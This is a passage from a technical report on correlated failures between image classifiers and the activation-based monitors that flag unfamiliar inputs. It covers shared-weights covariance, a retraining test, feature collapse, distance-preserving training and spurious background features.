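For an internal monitor, the common influence is W, the weights that a training run happens to produce. The law of total covariance then adds a third term:

P(network wrong and monitor silent) = E[θN] E[θM] + Cov(θN, θM) + E[CovW(N, M | x)].

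Here N is 1 if the network with weights W is wrong on x and 0 if it is right, and M is 1 if its monitor raises no alarm and 0 if it does. The last term, the shared-weights term, is the covariance of N and M over many training runs with the input held fixed, averaged over inputs. The covariance for an input is positive if the runs that get it wrong tend to be the ones in which the monitor raises no alarm. Salako and Strigini wrote about teams of programmers, and this report applies their model to a case they did not discuss by treating trained weights as the common influence.

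The shared-weights term could have either sign. In some training runs, an unfamiliar image may produce activations much like those of a familiar class. The network is then confidently wrong in the same runs in which the monitor raises no alarm, which makes the term positive. But the runs that get an image wrong may instead be those in which its activations fall between two classes, where a monitor is likely to raise an alarm. The term is then negative, and the monitor works better with the activations of the network it monitors than with those of another copy. Salako and Strigini proved that a common influence can never reduce the average rate of joint failure for two programs from identical processes. Their proof doesn't cover a network and its monitor, because the two do different jobs.

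Sharing may still be worthwhile even if the term is positive. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, studied programs debugged with the same test cases. If those tests miss the faults that affect some input, both programs keep those faults, so programs that failed independently on that input before testing no longer do so afterwards. For the same amount of testing per program, separate test suites therefore give fewer joint failures on average. But if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it may be better to run both suites on both programs, which makes the programs more alike but removes more faults from each. An internal monitor involves a similar trade-off, because the weights that may give it the network's blind spots also give it detailed information about how the network processed the input.

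Popov and Littlewood also describe a case in which sharing removes all the benefit. In back-to-back testing, testers trust any answer on which two programs agree. If programs that fail together always give the same wrong answer, this testing improves each program but does not change how often they fail together.

### A retraining test

Counting the joint failures of one network and its monitor cannot show how many are due to shared weights. Salako and Strigini describe a change called decoupling that would isolate the effect of sharing. It replaces a common influence with two independent draws from the same distribution, one for each part, and changes nothing else. Each part still fails as often as before, so any change in how often they fail together must come from removing the common influence.

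With neural networks, an experimenter could do this by retraining:

1. Train several copies of the network on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Fit the same kind of monitor to each copy, and set every threshold by the same rule.
3. Run all the copies and monitors on the same test inputs, recording which answers are wrong and which monitors are silent.
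4. Count the joint failures of each network with its own monitor, then with the monitors of the other copies.

In a swapped pair, copy 2's monitor reads copy 2's activations for an input, and its verdict is applied to copy 1's answer. The average joint failure rate for swapped pairs estimates E[θN θM]. The average rate for networks with their own monitors minus the swapped rate gives the shared-weights term. The swapped rate minus the product of the overall error rate and the overall rate of silence gives the covariance in difficulty. Ten copies provide ten pairs with their own monitors and ninety swapped pairs, but the ninety reuse the same ten networks, so the margin of error should reflect the number of copies.

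The example from the opening section shows why the comparison is useful. On 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, each copy gets 400 wrong and each monitor is silent on 200. The table gives the average number of joint failures for three invented patterns:

| Pattern across copies | Own monitor | Another copy's monitor | Shared-weights term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors vary by copy, and monitors tend to miss their own copy's errors | 160 | 80 | +0.08 |
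| All copies make the same errors, and all monitors miss the same inputs | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Errors vary by copy, and monitors catch all their own copy's errors | 0 | 80 | −0.08 |

Where the errors vary by copy, every input in this example has a θN of 0.4 and a θM of 0.2.

An engineer with only one copy could not distinguish the two patterns with 160 joint failures, since phi is 0.41 in both. But they call for different remedies. If the errors vary by copy, letting the monitor read a second copy would halve the joint failures. If all copies make the same errors, a second copy would add computation without reducing joint failures, so the monitor would need a new source of information, such as different training data or another sensor. And if monitors already catch their own copy's errors, switching to another copy would raise joint failures from zero to 80.

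Copies retrained with new seeds differ only in their weights. They share the same training data, labels and architecture, so any blind spots that these cause remain in θN and θM and appear in the covariance in difficulty. Also drawing a fresh sample of training data for each copy would move the effect of the particular sample into the last term. The test also averages over copies, whereas the safety of a deployed system depends on the joint failures of one particular network and monitor, which may change whenever the network is trained further.

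Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ(x) for conventional software, because that would require many independently written programs. Estimating it for small neural networks is practical, because training many of them takes a manageable amount of computing time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 60,000 separately trained CIFAR-10 networks for each of several training lengths. Accuracy on the test images averaged 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%.

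The study also split the test images into two halves to check whether random seeds that gave higher accuracy were better in general. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, but after long training, independent errors on individual images explained the differences in accuracy. In the retraining test, a training run that went badly overall might produce both a worse network and a worse monitor, which would add to the shared-weights term. That effect is probably small in fully trained networks. However, the copies evidently do make some different errors, and the term would have to be zero if they didn't.

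Nobody appears to have published the retraining test for a network and its internal monitor. Most studies of monitors can't isolate the effect of shared weights because they use only one trained network. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), for example, tests a monitor that reads activations at five points in a single pretrained image classifier. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures the reliability of several networks used together, but it compares whole object detectors.

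Two studies of language models come closer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the right kind of comparison because it includes models that differ only in random seed. A model's answers to questions about language agreed better with the word probabilities of similar models, such as those differing only in seed, than with those of less similar models. But the study tested the models' own answers and had no monitor reading their activations.

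In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from its activations at the end of a question whether its answer would be correct. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations for the same question. Across the full test sets, probes that read the model's own activations had no reliable advantage.

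The reason may be that the models find the same questions hard. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects what is hard for one model can predict many of another's errors. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these factual questions, probes trained on a model's own activations outperformed probes trained on another model's by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of AUROC on average across layers, in a comparison that also included activations from a larger fourth model. They had no advantage on the mathematical questions.

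The factual result suggests that a model's activations contain some information about its own particular errors, which would tend to make the shared-weights term negative. But selecting questions on which the models disagree probably exaggerates the advantage of reading the model's own activations. A probe that reads the other model has learned to rely on signs that the other model will succeed, because the two usually succeed together, and on the selected questions those signs are always misleading.

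Unlike the retraining test, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of the weights, because the three models differ in architecture and training data too. Its results are AUROCs rather than the retraining test's counts of joint failures at a given threshold. Retraining copies of a single model and setting each copy's monitor to the same false-alarm rate would avoid both problems.

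## What the network discards before the detector can read it

The retraining test would show how often a network and its monitor fail together because of the weights they share, but not how the weights cause those joint failures. One possible cause is that the network's early layers discard whatever makes an input unusual, which leaves nothing for a monitor that reads later layers to detect.

### Inputs with the same activations

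Let h(x) stand for the activations that an internal monitor reads, whichever layer they come from. The monitor computes its score from them by some rule g, so s(x) = g(h(x)). Suppose that an unfamiliar input x and a familiar input x′ produce the same activations. Then

s(x) = g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) = s(x′).

Two inputs form a collision when they produce the same activations at the layer the monitor reads. The monitor then gives both inputs the same result, and the network's later layers give both the same answer. The opening section covered the second-to-last layer, but this holds for any layer the monitor reads and any rule g, even a second neural network trained on millions of examples.

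Exact collisions may be rare, but near-collisions cause the same problem if the score changes slowly. Suppose that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two sets of activations. Then

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L × ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes straight-line length. If x′ scores above the threshold by a margin m, the monitor also accepts every input whose activations lie within m/L of h(x′). For the nearest-neighbour score from the opening section, L is 1, because moving a point by some distance changes its distance to each stored point by at most that much.

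A monitor with a larger L can pick out smaller differences. The Mahalanobis distance, another common score, measures a shift in each direction relative to the training data's spread in that direction. If the spread is 0.001, a shift of 0.01 counts as ten times the spread. So a better scoring rule may help with a near-collision, though not with an exact one.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, produced near-collisions deliberately. For each of ten image classifiers, they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until its activations at a chosen stage closely matched those of a natural photograph. When they matched a late stage, the result often still looked like noise. People who sorted such images into 16 categories did little better than chance, but the classifiers recognised them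 as reliably as the original photographs. When they matched an early stage, the result looked much like the original, which fits the fact that later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer has lost.

Other networks also tended to fail on the images that people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network discards some differences that its task does not require it to discard. A monitor that reads a different network might therefore distinguish two images that produce nearly the same activations in the first. Because the researchers searched for these images, the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how often a camera would produce one.

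### When a missed input is also a wrong answer

If a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same activations, a monitor that accepts the first must also accept the second, but the network's answer to the unfamiliar input may still be right. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) gives an example with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, regardless of x₂, except for occasional random flips. A network can therefore reach the best possible accuracy while its activations keep x₁ and drop x₂.

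Now the network receives the input (1, 1000). Its x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data, but the activations are the same as for (1, 0), so the monitor accepts it. The network correctly outputs +1. Whether the monitor should have raised an alarm depends on what x₂ represents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues would want an alarm if x₂ were an abnormal medical measurement, but not if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

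A small change to the example makes the network's output wrong. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ when x₂ lies between −10 and 10 and the opposite sign otherwise. Values outside that range occur less than once in 10²² draws, so the training data would look the same as before and produce the same network. The monitor still accepts (1, 1000) and the network still outputs +1, but the correct label is now −1.

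There are four combinations, depending on whether the activations keep x₂ and whether an extreme x₂ matters:

| | Extreme x₂ leaves the right answer unchanged | Extreme x₂ reverses the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations drop x₂ | Accepted and right (harmless miss) | Accepted and wrong (joint failure) |
| Activations keep x₂ | Flagged and right (false alarm) | Flagged and wrong (error caught) |

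The bottom row assumes that the monitor reacts to extreme values of x₂ and that the final layer still uses only x₁. Suppose an extreme x₂ reverses the correct answer for a share q of the extreme inputs. If the activations drop x₂, the network and monitor fail together on that share, and there are no false alarms. If the activations keep x₂, the monitor raises false alarms on the remaining 1 − q, but there are no joint failures. A designer cannot use the training data to choose between these options, because it contains no extreme inputs from which to estimate q.

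More generally, if two colliding inputs have different right answers, the network must be wrong on at least one of them. The monitor then either flags both or accepts both, and accepting both gives at least one joint failure. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed such pairs in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that could run backwards, from its last layer to an image. The last layer held 1,000 class values, which determined the answer, and many other values that the classifier ignored. They combined the class values of one photograph with the ignored values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

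A monitor that reads only the output, such as softmax confidence, would miss the error whenever it accepted the first photograph. A monitor that also read the ignored values could tell the two images apart, because this network keeps the information it doesn't use. The network was wrong on 29.5% of ordinary test photographs, about the same as standard networks of the time, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues also obtained close matches in the outputs of an ordinary network.

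### Why training for accuracy discards information

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term "feature collapse" for a network's tendency to map unfamiliar inputs onto the activations of familiar ones. Training makes this more likely because the loss, the quantity that training minimises, depends only on the network's answers. In the two-number example, any weight that lets x₂ influence the answer adds errors, so training shrinks it. A hidden unit could carry x₂ without affecting the answer, but this would not reduce the loss. Most training recipes also include weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, which gradually shrinks any weight that does not help reduce the loss.

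The network may discard even features that indicate the class. If either of two features is enough to classify every training example correctly, the standard loss does little to make the network keep both. Jacobsen and colleagues consider this a major cause of the failures they found.

The problem should be worse when all the training images come from one narrow source, such as a single type of microscope slide. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, point out that whatever the images have in common cannot help to tell the classes apart, so training does not push the network to represent it. On eight such datasets, they trained networks with 2,048 activations in the second-to-last layer and calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which those activations vary. On six of the datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15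 times the number of classes. It was about 62 times the number of classes for photographs of rocks and 13 times for photographs of rubbish, two datasets whose classes contain very varied images.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the nearest-neighbour scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be at most ε + 4τ² apart, where ε measures how much the two groups differ within the few main directions and τ² limits the average squared length of the activations outside them. If both are small, the scores overlap almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies the small directions, but designers usually add a constant to the measured spread to limit how much it magnifies noise. The constant also limits how much of the lost signal the distance can recover.

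The collapse shrank the evidence that an input was unfamiliar without removing it. In 28 of 30 comparisons across the six datasets, activations outside the main directions were larger on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

Designers cannot detect feature collapse from accuracy on familiar data. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with networks that perform equally well on a toy problem, although one has collapsed. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the concentration of activations that helps separate classes also makes networks blind to simple geometric structures.

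Tight clusters do not always make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that they became harder to detect when an extra training term pulled each class towards its centre. But Sun and colleagues' retraining, described in the opening section, also pulled images of the same class together, and it made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Detection depends on whether unfamiliar inputs end up inside the clusters, which compactness alone does not determine.

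### What earlier layers recover

If two inputs produce identical activations at one layer, they also do so at every later layer that depends only on that layer's output. A monitor that reads an earlier layer may therefore detect differences that later layers have lost.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of unfamiliar input this helps with. At several layers of an image classifier, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations with a limited number of active features. Their monitor compares an input's features with the average for the predicted class, then averages the result across layers. Close-ups of textures and photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects stood out most at earlier layers. Drawings and other artistic versions of known objects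 stood out most at the final layer, as did objects from outside the classifier's classes in one test set.

Combining layers improved this monitor's AUROC on every dataset. With the classifier ViT-B/16, it missed 26% of inputs from eight datasets of unfamiliar content, compared with 34% for the best of seven rival scores. With ResNet-50, an older design, it missed 30.5%, slightly more than the best rival's 29.3%. Earlier layers also helped the nearest-neighbour score, but they sometimes made a variant of the Mahalanobis distance worse. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) similarly finds that replacing the final layer with a single earlier one gives small, inconsistent gains, while averaging over several layers helps more.

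The collision argument shows only that a monitor cannot use information that is absent. Early layers contain nearly everything about an unfamiliar object, but in a form so close to raw pixels that a simple distance may not reveal that the object is new. The changes easiest to detect in early layers, such as blur and noise, often leave the network's answer right, as mild brightening did in the opening section. Some of the gain from early layers may therefore be false alarms, and Karmacharya and colleagues did not measure how many of the flagged images the network had got wrong.

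### Training that preserves distances

Another approach is to prevent the network from discarding differences in the first place. Designers aim for activations that satisfy

a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with a greater than zero. The left side rules out collisions, since different inputs must have different activations. The right side stops small changes in the input from causing very large ones in the activations. The upper limit alone is no protection, because a network that gives every input the same activations satisfies it perfectly.

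Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), learns a central point for each class and gives an input a closeness K to each one:

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d² is the average squared difference between the input's transformed activations and the central point, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls. The network chooses the closest class, and the monitor flags inputs that are far from every class. To discourage collapse, training adds a gradient penalty,

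λ × (‖∇ΣK‖² − 1)²,

where ∇ΣK is the rate at which the total closeness changes as the input changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It penalises rates below 1 as well as above it, so the network cannot simply ignore changes around the training examples. In a two-dimensional test, penalising only the high rates did not work.

On CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 90.6%, so much of the gain made up for DUQ's weaker detection without the penalty. A group of five separately trained networks scored 93.3%. On small pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, the penalty hardly helped, and strong settings made detection worse.

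The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network responds to every change in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but the gradient at each image points in only one direction, and the network can still be insensitive to changes at right angles to it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

Spectral normalisation is cheaper and limits the weights directly. It relies on residual blocks, which add their result to their input, so that a block computes r(x) = x + g(x). For two inputs,

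r(x) − r(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)).

If g stretches distances by at most a factor α, and α is less than 1, the difference between g's outputs for two inputs is too small to cancel the difference between the inputs themselves. The block therefore multiplies the distance between the inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the limits over n blocks as (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. To keep α small, the training program measures the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector and scales the weights down if that factor exceeds a limit.

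These limits become loose in deep networks. With α at 0.5 and ten blocks, two inputs could end up a thousand times closer together or 58 times further apart. The lower limit also cannot hold for all possible inputs to a typical image classifier. ResNet-50, for example, turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 2,048 activations, and any continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions must give some different inputs the same output.

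Two well-known methods combine spectral normalisation with different scores. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the final layer with one whose uncertainty grows as inputs get farther from the training data. DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), estimates how densely the training data fills each region of the activations and flags inputs that fall in sparse regions. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks, using close to the computation needed to run one network.

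### Whether preserving distances helps to catch errors

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these scores could separate wrong answers from right ones as inputs gradually became less familiar. They used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the network had to classify every pixel. Their simplest baseline was softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the output probabilities are spread across the classes. These are the AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones:

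| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 85.4% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | none (training did not converge) |
| DDU | 67.3% | 46.7% |

DDU did worse than guessing on the driving scenes, although such methods were competitive at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Only SNGP kept up with softmax entropy in every test, and it was the only distance-preserving method in the study to take its uncertainty from the network's predicted probabilities. Postels and colleagues explain that activations contain much information unrelated to whether an answer is right, so a score based only on distance or density in the activations also reacts to irrelevant changes. In the two-number example, keeping x₂ catches more errors only if extreme values of x₂ tend to occur with errors.

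Making the constraint stronger did not reliably help either. With DUQ, a stronger penalty was associated with worse separation of right and wrong answers on rotated digits. Postels and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance between images is the wrong thing to preserve. In a colour photograph 224 pixels square, with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 39, while turning a 20-by-20-pixel patch from black to white moves it about 35. By this measure, the slight brightening is the larger change, even if the patch covers a road sign.

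*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirms that distance constraints reduce feature collapse but attributes most of the effect to the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. When the network was trained on ordinary digits, an architecture that forced its activations to keep colour even lowered its performance on coloured digits.

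Distance preservation has done better on tables of numbers, where straight-line distance is more meaningful. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, used 13 datasets with between 4 and 21 input columns. They generated the target values themselves, so they could calculate a network's expected error at each point, given the training data. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's activations, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and expected error by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay raised it by at most about half as much. Further analysis linked the benefit to better-preserved distances for only two of the four methods. Ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much their members disagree, did not benefit.

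Wizgall and colleagues also trained networks on data about white wines and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify red ones. The best distance-preserving networks had AUROCs of about 98%, but so did a plain Mahalanobis distance on the raw measurements. The researchers then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. SNGP's AUROC fell to 55%, compared with 67% for an ensemble and 95% for a classifier trained to tell the two kinds apart. The red wines still had different combinations of acidity and sulphur dioxide, which distance alone could not reveal. This was one small test, with about 134 wines of each kind, but it suggests that a distance-preserving network may give a monitor little more information than the raw input does.

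*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) includes a more direct alternative, which is to append the raw input to the activations. Any two different inputs then look different to the monitor, however much the network discards. But the monitor no longer relies only on the network's activations, and for images it again needs a meaningful way to compare pixels.

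Yang and colleagues try to preserve useful differences rather than pixel distances. They take the activations of DINOv2, a second network trained on a wide range of images, and remove the directions that separate the classes. They then train the guarded network to predict what remains, alongside its usual task. Neither DINOv2 nor the extra output is needed after training. On ResNet-50, this method cut the nearest-neighbour score's miss rate by an average of 13 percentage points for images from entirely different sources, without reducing classification accuracy. None of the network's classes is right for such images, so every miss is a joint failure, and the joint failure rate fell by the same amount.

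A detector using DINOv2's activations missed only 1% of images from other sources, but it missed 81% of images that came from the same source as the training data and belonged to a class left out of training. Those images differ from familiar ones mainly in the details that separate one class from another, and DINOv2 had not learned to emphasise those details.

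## Familiar features and shared shortcuts

A monitor can miss an unfamiliar input even if the activations retain information about what makes it unusual. A network learns to respond to patterns that helped it classify the training images, such as fur, wheels or water. If an unfamiliar image contains enough of these patterns, its activations may look normal to the monitor, whatever else the image contains.

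### Detecting what is missing

In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that monitors reading a classifier's learned features work mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, and hardly at all by detecting that new ones are present. Their main example was a monitor that uses the highest logit as its score. The logit for class k is a weighted sum,

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ zⱼ,

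where zⱼ is the activation of feature j and wₖⱼ is that feature's weight for class k. A new object contains fewer of the patterns the network has learned, so fewer of the terms are large and the highest logit falls. The new object's own distinctive patterns contribute little, because training gave the network no reason to develop features for them.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, ran it on all ten, and counted the activations above 1. Images from the six known classes averaged about ten such activations, while images from the four new classes averaged about six.

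They then tested whether the missing activations belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as boats and dogs, and held out seven others. They identified the features that depended on the object by blurring it in photographs of the known kinds and leaving its surroundings sharp. Among 857 photographs of new objects, the object features that normally raise a class's logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the photograph with the lowest score, weaker activity in these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and all other features together lowered it by 1.3. But in the photographs of new objects that the monitor rated most familiar, the same features were more active than in an average photograph of a known object.

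Two further results fit the hypothesis. Blurring the known objects made them look new, and the AUROC for separating known from new objects fell from 67% to 54%. In another experiment with ten known classes, training the network on 80 more classes raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, presumably because the network learned features specific enough that fewer new objects activate them.

The evidence is strongest for the highest logit. A distance score could also react to unusually high activations, but on the CIFAR-10 classes the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 60%, compared with 88% for the highest logit.

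The hypothesis implies that a monitor should miss a new object if a familiar one appears beside it. Dietterich and Guyer made this prediction but did not test it. Suppose a road camera captures a car and a fallen tree, and the classifier was not trained on fallen trees. The car activates its usual features, the highest logit stays high, and the monitor accepts the image. This is harmless if the network only has to name one object in the picture, since "car" is correct, but if a vehicle relies on the network to find obstacles, the network and its monitor have failed together. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately, which helps only if the program that locates objects can find kinds it was not trained on.

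When a new object shares most of its features with a known class, the network tends to mistake it for that class with high confidence. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

### Scoring what the features fail to explain

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add a second score that rises when part of an input has no counterpart in what the network has learned. Their method uses B-cos networks, which replace the usual weighted sums. If the angle between an input x and a unit's weights w is a, the size of the unit's output is

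‖x‖ × ‖w‖ × |cos a|ᴮ,

with the same sign as cos a. An ordinary weighted sum has B = 1. Sivaprasad and Fritz mostly use 1.5, which reduces the output further unless the input and weights point in nearly the same direction.

For any single input, all the layers of a B-cos network combine into one set of weights, W(x), which exactly summarises how the network computed its output. Training tends to align W(x) with the parts of the image that produced the output, so W(x) can be viewed as a picture of what the network used. The novelty score is

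1 − cos(angle between W(x) and x).

This score is near 0 if the picture closely matches the image and rises if the picture leaves much of the image unexplained. The monitor multiplies this score by a weight and adds the result to a familiarity score, which is the sum of the distances from the input's activations to those of the two nearest training images.

The novelty score compares W(x) with the image itself, so it can differ between two colliding images, at least when the comparison uses pixels. Sivaprasad and Fritz use pixels to find small visual defects. To find new kinds of object, they make the comparison at a middle or late layer, where the network may already have discarded some differences between the images.

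They tested the method on eight benchmarks. Six contain photographs of everyday objects and animals, flowers, birds, aircraft and cars. In these, they treated one class at a time as normal and the others as unfamiliar. The seventh paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class hardest to tell from it, such as dogs with wolves. The eighth, MVTec, contains manufactured items with defects. The method's AUROC averaged 94.6% across the eight benchmarks, compared with 93.9% for the best earlier method. On MVTec, the new method reached 89%, well below the 99% of a method designed for such defects.

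The effect on misses was larger. Adding the novelty score reduced them by about 40% on the cars, the paired classes and MVTec. The paper's abstract calls these errors false negatives, which are misses, but its results section calls them false positives. Sivaprasad and Fritz chose the best threshold for each class using the correct answers, which a designer would not have for inputs nobody foresaw, so the reduction could be smaller in practice. Among the paired classes, accuracy at telling dogs from wolves rose from 78% to 91%, but accuracy at telling trucks from pickup trucks stayed at 83%.

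### Familiar backgrounds

The familiar features in an unfamiliar image may be in the background. Photographs of ducks usually show water, so a network can classify many of them correctly by recognising the water. A feature that predicts the correct answer in the training data but doesn't make it correct is called a shortcut, or a spurious feature.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied what shortcuts do to monitors. They treat an image x as the product of two sets of features,

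x = τ(u, v),

where τ is the process that turns features into pixels. The invariant features u, such as the shape of a beak, determine the class. The environmental features v, such as the background, merely tend to occur with it. For a network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, a boat on a lake has new invariant features and familiar environmental ones. Ming and colleagues call this a spurious unfamiliar input. A cat indoors is a non-spurious one, since both sets of features are new.

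Their theorem concerns two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with class 1 making up a share η of the images. The invariant features are normally distributed around yμ with variance σ². The training images come from several environments, and in environment e the environmental features are normally distributed around yμₑ with variance σₑ². If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the averages μₑ are linearly independent, then some direction p satisfies

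p·μₑ / σₑ² = β

with the same positive β in every environment. Along this direction, the background is equally good evidence of the class everywhere in the training data. The best classifier that uses both u and p·v has log-odds for class 1 of

2μ·u/σ² + 2β(p·v) + log(η/(1 − η)).

Now suppose the input is an unfamiliar object whose features u are at right angles to μ, so that they favour neither class. The first term is zero, and the probability of class 1 depends only on the background:

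P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[2β(p·v) + log(η/(1 − η))])).

For any confidence c between 0 and 1, a background with

p·v = (1/2β) × log[c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c))]

produces exactly that confidence. The classifier can therefore be as sure as one likes about an image that contains nothing relevant to either class.

Such a background need not be unusual. If the classes are equally common and β and σₑ are both 1, confidence reaches 99% when p·v is 2.3. In the training images of class 1, p·v averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about a tenth of them have backgrounds at least that strong. The average background in that class gives a confidence of 88%.

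Training favors the shortcut because it helps predict the training labels. If the classes are equally common and σₑβ is greater than ‖μ‖/σ, a classifier that uses only the shortcut makes fewer errors than one that uses only the invariant features. Methods that look for features with a stable relationship to the label will not reject the shortcut, because its relationship to the label is the same in every training environment.

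The theorem is about confidence, however. The activations in this model still include u, which lies around μ or −μ for familiar objects and may lie near zero for the new one. A distance score could then detect the new object if ‖μ‖ is large compared with σ.

### Strengthening the false correlation

Ming and colleagues tested the effect on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. They varied r, the share of waterbirds shown on water and of landbirds shown on land. At r = 0.5, the background carries no information about the class. The spurious unfamiliar inputs were landscapes without birds, and the non-spurious ones were house numbers and two sets of other scenes. The monitor used the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, with a threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images.

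| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: familiar backgrounds without birds | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| Missed: other unfamiliar images | 19% | 37% | 51% |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 96.9% | 96.6% | 94.7% |

The correlation explains only part of the result in the first row. The monitor missed 60% of the empty landscapes even when the background was useless for classification, perhaps because a familiar background is enough to make the activations look ordinary. The increase to 74% is also about as large as the standard deviation between training runs, which was 12 to 13 percentage points.

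Ming and colleagues found clearer evidence with a simpler dataset. They trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 on backgrounds of four colours, then tested them with other digits on the same backgrounds. The monitor missed 5% of the new digits when colour and digit were uncorrelated, and 30% when 0 and 1 each appeared on their own two colours 90% of the time. Accuracy on familiar digits stayed above 99.9% throughout, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the monitor's higher miss rate.

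They also compared types of monitor, again with thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images. CelebA, the third dataset, contains photographs of celebrities. The network had to recognise grey hair, the shortcut was being male, and the spurious unfamiliar inputs were bald men. Each cell of the table gives the miss rate for spurious unfamiliar inputs, then the rate for non-spurious ones.

| Score | What it reads | Coloured digits | Waterbirds (r = 0.7) | CelebA |
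|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Output | 43% / 3% | 75% / 48% | 84% / 23% |
| Energy | Output | 30% / 8% | 74% / 37% | 71% / 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 15% / 0.04% | 69% / 0.8% | 79% / 2% |
| Gram matrices | Activations | 4% / 0.05% | 58% / 0.7% | 81% / 3% |

The Gram score checks whether pairs of features are active together in the usual way. Both activation-based scores detected nearly all the images with new backgrounds, including most of those that softmax confidence missed. With familiar backgrounds, they helped a lot on the digits, much less on the birds, and not consistently on the faces. A monitor tested only on images with new backgrounds could therefore seem almost perfect and still miss most of the unfamiliar objects that appear in familiar places.

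### One cause for both failures

A shortcut is the clearest common cause of joint failures, because one learned feature can both produce the wrong answer and keep the monitor from flagging the input. A photograph of an empty lake activates the network's water features, which raise the waterbird logit, so the network answers "waterbird". The higher logit also raises the softmax confidence and the energy score, so a monitor using either is likely to accept the answer. The water features also bring the activations closer to those of the training waterbirds, which makes a distance score less likely to detect the problem.

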